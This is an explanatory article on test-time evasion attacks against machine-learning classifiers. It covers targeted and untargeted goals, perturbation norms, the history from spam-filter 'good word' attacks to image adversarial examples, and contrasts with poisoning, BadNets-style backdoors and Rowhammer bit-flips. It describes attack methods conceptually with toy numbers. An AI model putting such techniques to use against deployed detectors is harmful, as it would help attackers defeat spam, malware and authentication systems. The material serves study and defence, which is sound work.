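# Evasion attacks at test time: forcing a chosen class or any wrong class

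## Classifiers, their errors and how evasion was discovered

An evasion attack makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output by deliberately changing its input, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might reword a message until a filter lets it through, or someone might alter the pixels of a photograph until an image-recognition program names the wrong object. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, which is a stricter requirement than in an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer will do.

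Evasion attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems and defences against them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers in this field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They write in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable despite this research.

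### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or the ten digits. Mathematically, it is a function whose input x is a list of numbers. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, the list has 784 brightness values, one per pixel. For an email, it may have one entry per word in the vocabulary, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The function's parameters, written θ, are the weights and biases set during training. The classifier uses x and θ to compute one raw score per class, called a logit.

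Logits can have any size and sign. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For three classes with logits z₁ = 2, z₂ = 1 and z₃ = −1, the first probability is p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)), and the three probabilities are about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, here the first. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so logits and probabilities give the same decision. A high probability does not guarantee a right answer, and an attacker can aim for a wrong answer with a high probability.

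A classifier assigns a class to every possible input in this way, including inputs that resemble nothing in particular. A class's decision region is the set of all inputs assigned to it, and a decision boundary is where two regions meet. The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. In the example, the first class has a margin of 1. A positive margin means the input lies inside the class's region, and a margin of zero means it lies on the boundary. An evasion attack moves the input across a boundary while its true class stays the same.

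With only two classes, one score is enough. A spam filter can compute a number g(x) and classify a message as spam if g(x) is above a threshold and as legitimate if it is below. Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail.

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is on an example with a known correct class. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is about 0.35 if the first class is correct and about 3.35 if the third is. A training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the loss over many labelled examples.

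The gradient of a function lists how fast the output changes as each input number increases slightly. Together, these rates give the direction in which the function rises fastest, and a small step the opposite way lowers it. In training, the algorithm takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and holds the examples fixed. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take a gradient with respect to the input x, which shows which pixels or words matter most and in which direction to change them. For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, this gradient is the list of weights w. It is the same for every input, so a word that helps to disguise one spam message helps to disguise any other.

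Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the training stage, when an algorithm fits the model to data, from the deployment stage, when the model makes predictions on new data. Evasion happens in the deployment stage, which researchers usually call test time or inference time. Corrupting the training data or the model itself is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

### How large a change is

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the answer "cat" would then be correct. An attack therefore needs a limit on how far the altered input x′ may be from the original x. Researchers usually state this limit with a norm, which measures the size of the difference x′ − x. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts the entries that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between x and x′, calculated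 as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single entry.

An attacker might change a four-pixel image, with brightness between 0 and 1, from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The pixels change by 0, +0.3, −0.4 and 0, so L0 is 2, L2 is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and L∞ is 0.4. If the attacker instead moves each pixel up or down by 0.25, L2 is still 0.5, but L0 rises to 4 and L∞ falls to 0.25. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm of x′ − x that the attacker is allowed. An L∞ budget of 0.3 would permit the second change but not the first, although both have the same L2 norm.

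The choice of distance measure affects how the altered image looks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes the result of L2 and L∞ attacks as a slight blur over the whole image. Under the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, an attack alters a few pixels heavily, and the result resembles salt-and-pepper noise. Early work on images used several such measures, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presents attacks tailored to three of them.

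A norm is only a stand-in for what the attacker has to preserve. An altered spam message must still sell something, and an altered malicious file must still do its damage. In spam and malware detection, the limit is often on how many words or keywords the attacker may add, sometimes with a rule that the attacker may not remove anything.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's inner workings and can at most send it inputs and read its outputs.

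### From spam filters to image networks

Spammers were evading classifiers before anyone had a theory of it. Statistical filters learned which words are typical of spam, so spammers wrote "vi@gra" and padded their messages with innocent words. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this into a mathematical problem. The filter is naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Each change to a message carries a penalty, and the attacker, who knows all the weights, looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that brings the sum below the threshold. If the attacker can only add words, and each carries the same penalty, the best plan is to add the most legitimate-looking words first.

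Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the untouched spam messages. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to a message, it missed all 481. Swapping words for synonyms worked less well, but the filter still missed 408. They also built a filter that took the attacker's strategy into account, and it missed only 93 messages when the attacker added words. But this test favored the filter, which had an exact model of what the attacker would do, while the attacker still assumed an ordinary filter.

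In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter, and instead studied how an attacker might reverse-engineer a classifier. In a second paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they attacked two kinds of filter they had trained on messages labelled by Hotmail users. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past it. When the attacker could send test messages first, 30 words did the same. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already stuffing their mail with random words. Words common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better.

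The figure of 150 is somewhat optimistic for the attacker because it is based on the best source of words for each filter, and an attacker without feedback cannot know which source that is. With words from Reuters news articles, the attack took only 112 additions against the naive Bayes filter but 735 against the other filter, for which Reuters was the worst of the four sources.

All these filters were linear, and the idea spread that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recount some evidence for this from 2013, when Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive strategy they could think of. Only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files evaded detection. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers, so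 a better-matched attack might still have evaded the detector.

The better method used the gradient, so it didn't need to invert anything. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), including Šrndić and Laskov, described it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper that they posted online four years later. The attack started from a malicious file and followed the gradient of the detector's score downhill in steps, within a fixed limit on changes to the file. The detectors worked from counts of keywords in the internal structure of a PDF. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, so the attack could only add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that seeks the widest possible gap between the two classes, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. Nonlinear SVMs were more secure, but attacks got past them too.

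Neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple nonlinear units, seemed at first to be much more robust. Their score was almost flat over large areas, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that drew the altered file towards known harmless files, and with this term the attack could evade the networks. The term also helped keep the attack out of regions where real files hardly ever occur. Training data provide very little information about these regions, and an attack that enters one may get stuck there without evading the classifier.

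The paper also has a small demonstration on handwritten digits, in which a "3" is altered so that the classifier labels it a "7". The researchers capped the total change at 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5 per cent of the maximum possible for an image of that size. Without the extra term, the altered images only weakly resembled a 7, and the classifier reliably misclassified them. Biggio and Roli later listed the paper's attack as the first of its kind on nonlinear algorithms. Those algorithms appear in the PDF tests, while the digit experiment used a linear SVM.

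The result that made the subject famous came in December of the same year. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that changes too small for people to notice could make deep neural networks, which have many layers, misclassify photographs. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. They revised the paper until February 2014, which partly explains why some people date it to 2013 and others to 2014.

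Biggio and his colleagues worked on spam and malware detection, where real attackers try to evade the detector. They asked how confidently wrong an attacker could make the classifier within a given budget, because a small shift of the threshold can catch an input that only just crosses the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would alter the answer. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected to see a different background or a reshaped object, but the changes were almost invisible. Both measures are still in use. The smallest sufficient change shows how sensitive a model is, while Biggio and Roli argue that a security assessment should let the attacker use the whole budget.

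Many later papers date the field from 2014. *DeepFool* (2015), for instance, which presents another method of altering images, credits Szegedy's group with first introducing and studying "adversarial instability". Biggio and Roli call the 2014 date the primary misconception about the field. They date the first work to 2004, with the spam filters, and mention even earlier experiments in which fake fingerprints made of plastic-like material fooled identity checks. Biggio has a stake in this as the lead author of one of the overlooked papers, but the spam results settle the point. Szegedy's group added the discovery that highly accurate image networks fail on changes that nobody would notice. Image networks also tell many classes apart. A spam filter has only two classes, so an attacker can cause only one wrong answer, while a network with a hundred classes gives the attacker ninety-nine to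 choose from.

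## What the attacker wants: which inputs and which wrong answers

Let f(x) be the class that a classifier assigns to an input x, and let y be the input's correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the attacker finds an altered input x′, within the perturbation budget, for which f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t, where t is a wrong class that the attacker picked beforehand.

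Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and horse, and gives a photograph of a dog the logits 2, 1 and −1. After an attack the logits are 0.9, 1.1 and −0.5, so the classifier answers "cat". The attack has succeeded if the attacker wanted "cat" or any wrong answer, but failed if the attacker wanted "horse", even though the logit for horse went up. An untargeted attacker has to make the margin of the correct class negative, while a targeted attacker has to make the margin of the target class t positive.

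In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define the untargeted goal as the set of all x′ with f(x′) ≠ y, and the targeted goal as the set of all x′ with f(x′) = t. The second set lies inside the first, so a classifier's accuracy can't be lower against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones if both attackers have the same budget and search well. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) apply this check to a defence paper that reports higher accuracy against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. They take such a result as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, for instance because the attack algorithm got stuck.

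Some attackers would accept any of several wrong classes, but not every wrong class. Gilmer and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that admits anyone on a list, so an intruder has to pass as somebody on the list but doesn't care who. The goal is f(x′) ∈ T, where T is the set of classes the attacker would accept, in this case the people on the list. The attack is targeted if T contains only one wrong class and untargeted if it contains all of them.

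The attacker also needs to know y to check whether f(x′) ≠ y. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that all evasion attacks assume this knowledge, and argue that an attacker who intercepts other people's inputs on the way to the classifier may not have it. Such an attacker could still check whether f(x′) = t. The only risk would be that the intercepted input already belonged to class t, which would make the classifier's answer correct.

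### Which inputs and which error

The word "targeted" can describe either the inputs the attacker goes after or the wrong answer the attacker wants, and these are separate choices. A spammer may need to get one particular message through a filter or may be happy if any advertisement gets through. Gilmer and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with distinguishing these two cases in early work on spam. A 2006 paper by Barreno's group was also one of the first to sort attacks on machine learning into types, and later taxonomies build on it.

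Biggio and Roli call the choice of inputs "attack specificity" and the choice of wrong answer "error specificity". An attack is "targeted" if it is aimed at a specific set of samples, such as those of one user, and "indiscriminate" if any sample will do. It is "error-specific" if the attacker wants one particular class and "error-generic" if any wrong class will do. All four combinations occur among the scenarios that Gilmer's group describes.

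| | Any wrong class will do | Only one chosen class will do |
|---|---|---|
| **One particular input** | A pirate has to stream a particular boxing match past a copyright filter | An intruder has to pass a face check as one particular employee |
| **Any input of some kind** | A troll wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network | A burglar wants any innocent-sounding recording that makes a voice assistant unlock the house |

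Both filters in the left-hand column have only two classes, so those two examples would fit the right-hand column as well.

Biggio and Roli's careful vocabulary did not become standard. They declined to follow a paper that used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the kind of error, because those words already had another meaning. Miller and colleagues use the same two words for the kind of error in evasion attacks. When they restate the early terminology, they define a targeted attack on training as one that gets particular samples assigned to a chosen class, which combines the choice of inputs with the choice of wrong answer. Most recent work uses "targeted" and "untargeted" to describe only which wrong answer the attacker wants. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, follows this usage. It measures the success of a targeted attack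 by the share of samples that the model puts in the chosen class, and that of an untargeted attack by the share that the model gets wrong in any way.

The older meaning is still used in work on poisoning. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples, but in the main text they call an evasion attack targeted if the attacker selects the class. Readers therefore have to work out from context which meaning applies.

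Vassilev and colleagues' definition of evasion has a related flaw. They first describe adversarial examples as samples whose classification the attacker can change to "an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which, read literally, covers only targeted attacks. A page later, they say that evasion attacks can be targeted or untargeted, and the definition in their glossary requires only that the altered sample cause a misclassification or other misbehaviour. The wider definition fits the literature, because the narrower one would exclude *DeepFool*, which they list among the notable evasion attacks and describe as untargeted.

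The choice of inputs also affects what a success rate means. In most experiments the attacker has to make the attack work on a random test image. A spammer or a troll can try many inputs and use whichever works. If a targeted attack succeeds on 5 per cent of inputs, and the successes are independent, an attacker who can try 50 inputs has a chance of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, of at least one success. A low success rate on random inputs is therefore reassuring only if the attacker can't choose the input.

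### Papernot's four goals

The best-known list of goals comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It runs from the least demanding to the most demanding:

- Confidence reduction: the attacker makes the classifier less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification: the attacker changes the answer to any class other than the original one.
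- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces an input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class, for example a set of speckles that it reads as a digit.
- Source/target misclassification: the attacker takes a specific input, such as an image of one digit, and adds speckles until the classifier reads it as another chosen digit.

Papernot's second goal, misclassification, corresponds to the untargeted attack. The usual targeted attack is the fourth goal, and Carlini and colleagues treat "source-target misclassification" and "targeted attack" as synonyms. The third goal, targeted misclassification, is different because the attacker doesn't have to start from a real digit, so there may be no correct class.

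Later authors have read the list differently. In *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the third goal is to make the classifier label every adversarial sample "cat", and the fourth is to make it do so only for dogs. The goals differ here in how many source classes the attack covers, whereas in the original they differ in whether the attacker has to start from an existing input.

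*Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, notes that research on adversarial examples does not explore confidence reduction, probably because the classifier's answer stays right as long as the correct class keeps the highest score. Confidence reduction becomes a serious goal only when something depends on the confidence, for example when the system hands uncertain cases to a person.

### Evasion as an attack on integrity

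Taxonomies of attacks on machine learning also classify them by the harm they cause. Biggio and Roli distinguish violations of integrity, availability and privacy. An integrity violation lets the attacker evade detection while the system otherwise works normally. An availability violation stops legitimate users from using the system. A privacy violation reveals confidential information about the model, its data or its users to the attacker. Evasion is an integrity violation because, for example, a spammer's message gets through while the filter sorts everyone else's mail as before.

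Some hostile inputs at test time serve attacks other than evasion. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which send a model inputs that make it use far more energy or time than usual. These are attacks on availability, since the model may still answer every input correctly. An attacker may also send inputs only to learn about the model from its answers, which is an attack on privacy. The attacker may then use that information to prepare an evasion attack.

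The definition of an untargeted attack concerns a single input. A person who alters one photograph so that a filter misclassifies it has carried out an untargeted attack, even though the filter's performance on other people's photographs does not change. People sometimes confuse untargeted attacks with attacks on availability. Guo and colleagues write that the primary aim of an untargeted attack is to degrade the model's overall performance. This fairly describes an experiment in which a researcher attacks every image in a test set and measures the drop in accuracy.

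### Wrong compared with what

The condition f(x′) ≠ y compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with the correct class of the original input. Other comparisons are possible. Let c be the true labelling, so that c(x) is the correct class of x and y = c(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature:

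- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original input.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct class of the original input.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the correct class of the altered input.

The usual definition of an untargeted attack is thus the corrupted-instance definition. Szegedy's group, according to Diochnos and colleagues, used prediction change.

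The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input, so f(x) = c(x), and the change is too small to alter the correct class, so c(x) = c(x′). Diochnos's group call the second assumption truth proximity. Under both assumptions, f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same class, so comparing f(x′) with any of them gives the same result. With truth proximity alone, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still agree.

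The definitions can require very different numbers of changes to an input. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs that are strings of random bits and rules that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on bits 1 and 2, while the classifier has learned a rule that requires bits 1 to 20 to all be 1. On a typical input, about half of those 20 bits are 0, and both rules usually answer "no". The attacker has to flip every one of those zeros to change the classifier's answer to "yes", which takes about 10 flips on average. The attacker can make the classifier wrong by setting only bits 1 and 2 to 1, which takes about one flip on average. The correct answer is then "yes", but the classifier still answers "no" because of the other zeros.

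The classifier therefore looks ten times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition. The corrupted-instance definition gives a little under 8 flips, since the classifier already misclassifies about a quarter of the inputs and those need none. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for rules of this kind, prediction-change robustness is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the number of bits in the classifier's rule, while error-region robustness is at most one more than the number of bits in the shorter of the two rules. They also note that a textbook learning algorithm, FIND-S, ends up with an overlong rule for many true rules, so the example is plausible, at least within this class of problems.

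Photographs are different, because slightly changing a few pixels rarely turns a picture of a dog into a picture of something else. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) say in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that the three definitions are nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small changes. Disagreements arise when the classifier is inaccurate, the change is not small, or the correct class is itself in doubt. The table shows how each definition treats some of these cases.

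| Case | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier already calls a dog a cat, and the attacker changes nothing | Failure | Success | Success |
| The classifier already calls a dog a cat, and a small change makes it answer "dog" | Success | Failure | Failure |
| The attacker really turns the picture of a dog into one of a cat, and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat" | Success | Success | Failure |
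| The attacker really turns the picture of a dog into one of a cat, and the answer remains "dog" | Failure | Failure | Success |
| A small change makes the classifier take a dog for a similar breed | Success | Success | Success |

Carlini and colleagues note that many papers require the classifier to be right about x before the attack starts, but others don't. Gilmer and colleagues think errors on unmodified inputs matter for security. They describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will get a random input wrong. Many defences against small changes make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, so they increase the success rate of this attack. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point in a separate subsection. He thinks security depends on how often errors occur, but also on whether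 an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

If the attacker really turns the dog into a cat, only the error-region definition counts the answer "cat" as correct, which is partly why Diochnos's group prefer it. A perfect classifier, with f(x) = c(x) for every x, has no adversarial examples under that definition, but it can look very fragile under the other two because the attacker can change the object itself. The problem also arises in practice. Miller and colleagues criticise an attack on handwritten digits because its reported successes included altered digits that were ambiguous to people.

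Diochnos and colleagues mention an even stricter definition, under which the answer must differ from both c(x) and c(x′). This excludes the case where a dog has become a cat, whether the classifier answers "dog" or "cat". The definition seems too strict for the second-to-last case in the table, since a classifier that answers "dog" to a picture of a cat is wrong.

Some models can abstain, which is neither a right nor a wrong answer. If "don't know" counts as a class, then f(x′) ≠ y holds whenever the model abstains, and an untargeted attacker succeeds just by making it abstain. A targeted attacker gains nothing from this unless t is "don't know". Whether an abstention is harmful depends on the system. Miller and colleagues call the option to reject an input essential for authentication, such as controlling access to a building. The system should refuse an intruder, but an attacker who can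 make it refuse an employee has caused harm. Anyone evaluating a model that can abstain has to state which of these outcomes counts as a successful attack.

A nonsense image has no correct class. Papernot and colleagues describe how Nguyen and colleagues made images that look like noise to people but that a network labelled as a television with high confidence. All three definitions fail here because there was no original x, so f(x) and c(x) don't exist, and c(x′) exists only if the true labelling includes a class such as "nothing". Papernot's group count these "fooling images" as targeted misclassification without a source class, whereas *Adversarial Examples* leaves out images that people can't recognise. They aren't evasion attacks in the sense of altering an input, but a noise pattern that unlocked a stolen phone would still harm its owner.

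An attack that makes a classifier mistake one dog breed for a similar one succeeds under every definition but does little harm. An untargeted success rate counts this error the same as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Carlini and colleagues observe that in malware detection, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about the reverse. One remedy is to test targeted attacks that would cause the errors that matter. Another is to use a cost function that assigns a value to every possible error. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Barreno's group did this with separate cost functions for the attacker and the defender. Gilmer's group instead chose a yes-or-no definition of success, which is easier to use, but an untargeted success rate then doesn't measure how much harm the errors would do.

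The same problems arise for targeted attacks, because their definition also depends on what counts as "wrong". The requirement t ≠ y means t ≠ c(x). If the attacker chooses "cat" and then paints a cat over the dog, f(x′) = t holds, but the answer is correct. A sensible definition would also require t ≠ c(x′). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues remark that the definitions need some care for targeted attacks, and that one should also distinguish the average change over all pairs of source and target classes from the change the hardest pair requires.

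The error-region definition best describes what a mistake is, but using it in practice requires someone to determine the correct class of every altered input. Most researchers avoid this by keeping the budget small enough that they can assume x′ has the same class as x.

### Whether the change has to be invisible

Researchers often also justify small budgets by saying that the attacker has to avoid notice. Guo and colleagues still call imperceptibility crucial for practical attacks. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where this was true and found no convincing example.

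Gilmer's group sorted attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may make only changes that a person could not detect. The second may make any change that preserves the content. For example, viewers of a boxing match will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. The third may submit anything that doesn't look suspicious, and the fourth anything that carries the necessary content, such as an advertisement or working malware. The fifth, such as a thief alone with a stolen phone, may submit anything. The group gave realistic examples of every kind of attacker except the first, but well over fifty papers on defences had used rules closest to that kind.

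Many of these papers mention an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They object similarly to other examples. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, the people who review the photographs could still read it, so a spray that overexposes the plate would work better. Someone who alters a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum may lose the money again when a bank teller looks at the image.

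They concede that a less noticeable attack can be useful, because the attacker may be able to deny it or use it for longer. But they argue that an attacker who can't make an invisible change will settle for a visible one. The phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues discuss support this, since their makers relied on simple tricks such as cropping and blurring.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that an image has shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most images this is a large change under every common norm. Two images can be at the same L2 distance from an original, yet one looks almost unchanged and the other obviously damaged. So even an attacker who needed to make invisible changes would have many options that a norm budget rules out.

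Miller and colleagues point out that a larger change may be easier for an automatic detector to spot, so an attacker who faces a detector can't assume that a stronger attack will succeed more often. This is a better reason to expect small changes than the presence of a human observer, but it applies only to systems that have a detector. The attacker is then limited to changes the detector misses, and that limit need not be a norm.

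Small budgets have a stronger justification as a test. Gilmer and colleagues explain that Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the norm limit as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. An image close to one labelled "dog" still shows a dog, so a researcher can test millions of altered images without asking anyone to label them. Searching for the worst case also reveals errors that random testing would miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials of such a system would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

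Carlini and colleagues cite Gilmer's paper and accept that norm limits don't match real threats. They argue that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, although one that withstands small changes may still fail under other conditions. The first claim is sound if the attacker controls the exact input, as someone who uploads an image file does. It is weaker if the attacker can only put stickers on an object and can't control the camera, the distance or the light. Both groups, which include Goodfellow, agree that small changes are a limited model of real attacks, and they differ mainly on how valuable further work on that model is.

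Gilmer's group tested the second half of the argument on the strongest defence then available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had trained the model to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer's group ignored the limit and changed only the background, leaving alone every pixel within a distance of 2 from the digit's bright strokes. The digits remained legible, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. The group also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, without knowing the model's parameters or training data. It took a median of six attempts for the model to make a mistake.

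## Why the model's parameters stay the same

An evasion attack does not change the classifier's parameters θ, so the classifier treats the altered input x′ exactly as it would have before the attack. This is partly a matter of definition, because researchers have other names for attacks that corrupt the parameters. It also reflects what most attackers can do. For example, a spammer can send messages to a mail provider but usually can't edit the provider's filter.

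### Training changes θ and evasion changes x

Training and evasion can use the same loss function. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a classifier with parameters θ on an input x of class y.

- In training, the algorithm chooses θ to minimise the sum of L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over the training examples, which stay fixed.
- In untargeted evasion, the attacker chooses x′ within the perturbation budget to maximise L(θ, x′, y), while θ stays fixed.
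- In targeted evasion, the attacker chooses x′ within the budget to minimise L(θ, x′, t), again with θ fixed.

A targeted attacker lowers the loss for a wrong label t by adjusting the input x, much as training lowers the loss for the correct label by adjusting the parameters θ. Standard software for training neural networks can compute the gradient with respect to either x or θ, so the attacker needs no special tools.

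Because θ is fixed, the attacker can work on one input at a time, as Biggio and Roli note, and the result for one input has no effect on the next. Poisoning requires a harder calculation. Vassilev and colleagues describe how some poisoning attacks solve a bilevel problem, which is one optimisation inside another. The attacker chooses the training data, but the damage depends on the parameters that training produces from those data. To measure the effect of candidate poisoned data exactly, the attacker would have to retrain the model, whereas an evasion attacker can test a candidate input by running the finished classifier once.

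Suppose a detector computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ and flags an input if the score is positive. It flags the input (1, 1), which scores 2. Because the weights are (3, −1), an attacker can lower the score by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂. Changing each by 0.6 gives (0.4, 1.6), which scores 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 and is not flagged. A change of 0.5 would have been enough, because changing both numbers by δ in these directions lowers the score by 4δ.

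An attacker who could edit the detector might instead change its weights to (1, −1.5). The unaltered input (1, 1) would then score −0.5 and pass. But the new weights would apply to every input, including ones unrelated to the attack, such as (1, 0.8).

| | Weights | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | (3, −1) | (1, 1) scores 2 | (1, 0.8) scores 2.2 |
| Evasion | (3, −1) | (0.4, 1.6) scores −0.4 | (1, 0.8) scores 2.2 |
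| Rewritten weights | (1, −1.5) | (1, 1) scores −0.5 | (1, 0.8) scores −0.2 |

The rewritten detector also misses the second input. It misses every input with a positive x₁ and an x₂ between two-thirds of x₁ and three times x₁, all of which the old detector would have flagged. With only two weights to change, the attacker has little control over which other inputs are affected. A network with millions of parameters allows much narrower changes, so corrupted parameters often show up as errors on other inputs, but not always.

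### Consequences for attackers and defenders

An evasion attacker doesn't need write access to the model, only the ability to submit an input or alter something the system will photograph or record. Someone who could edit the weights could probably also edit the program around them and replace its answer without any machine learning.

Reading a model's parameters doesn't change them. A white-box attacker who knows that the weights are (3, −1) can calculate which way to move each number in the input and how far. Biggio and Roli count access to the weights as part of the attacker's knowledge, which they treat separately from capability, or what the attacker can manipulate. Someone who downloads an openly published model and edits it changes only a private copy.

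Because the parameters are fixed, a copy of the model stays accurate until the owner updates the original. The attacker can therefore try thousands of altered inputs on the copy and submit only one that works.

An integrity check on the model file finds nothing after an evasion attack. The check compares a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file, with one that the owner recorded earlier, and the two match because the attack doesn't change the file. A match doesn't prove that the model is sound, though. If someone poisoned the training data, the parameters were already wrong when the owner recorded the hash.

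After an evasion attack, unaltered inputs still get the same answers, at least if the model handles each input separately. The owner could rerun the whole test set and measure the same accuracy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this kind of monitoring usually detects poisoning that reduces a model's overall performance. But to detect evasion, the owner has to examine the inputs.

The weakness existed before the attack and remains after it. The input (0.4, 1.6) will still pass tomorrow, even if the owner restarts the system or restores the model from a backup. The owner could block that exact input, but (0.41, 1.59) scores −0.36 and passes too. A lasting fix has to change the model, for example through adversarial training, or add another check in front of it.

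### Attacks that do change the parameters

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on a spam filter in which the training spam contained long sequences of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and blocked legitimate messages more often, even though their senders had altered nothing.

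In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters more directly. For example, in federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send their updates to a central server, so a compromised participant can send a malicious update. A supplier can also deliver a model that is already corrupt. Biggio and Roli describe attackers who manipulate a trained network and publish it so that others will build systems on it.

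A backdoor attack takes place partly during training and partly at test time. In BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues list as the first backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The classifier learns to associate the patch, or trigger, with that class. At test time, the attacker adds the patch to an ordinary image, and the classifier assigns the image to the target class. Miller and colleagues point out that the attacker wants the classifier to label all other images as usual, because a drop in accuracy could reveal the attack.

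When an attacker triggers a backdoor, the attack looks just like targeted evasion. The attacker alters an input, and the parameters don't change while the model processes it. But in a backdoor attack, the attacker has already corrupted the parameters. One could test for this by showing the same altered input to a model trained on clean data, but the owner of a suspect model rarely has one. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Whether an incident was evasion may therefore depend on the model's history, which its behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

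A bit-flip attack changes the parameters of a model that is already running. A computer stores each parameter in memory as a string of bits, one of which usually gives the sign. Flipping the sign bit of the weight 3 turns it into −3, and the input (1, 1) then scores −4 and passes the detector. An attacker who runs a program on the same machine may be able to flip that bit with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Vassilev and colleagues mention Rowhammer as a way to extract a model's parameters, so an attacker can use the same technique to learn the parameters or to change them.

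An integrity check on the stored model file would miss a bit-flip that corrupts a weight only in memory. The wrong weight applies to every input until the model is reloaded from the file. Evasion affects only the inputs the attacker alters, and reloading the model does not stop it.

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What the attacker alters | State of the parameters when the model errs |
|---|---|---|---|
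| Evasion | Test time | The input | As normal training left them |
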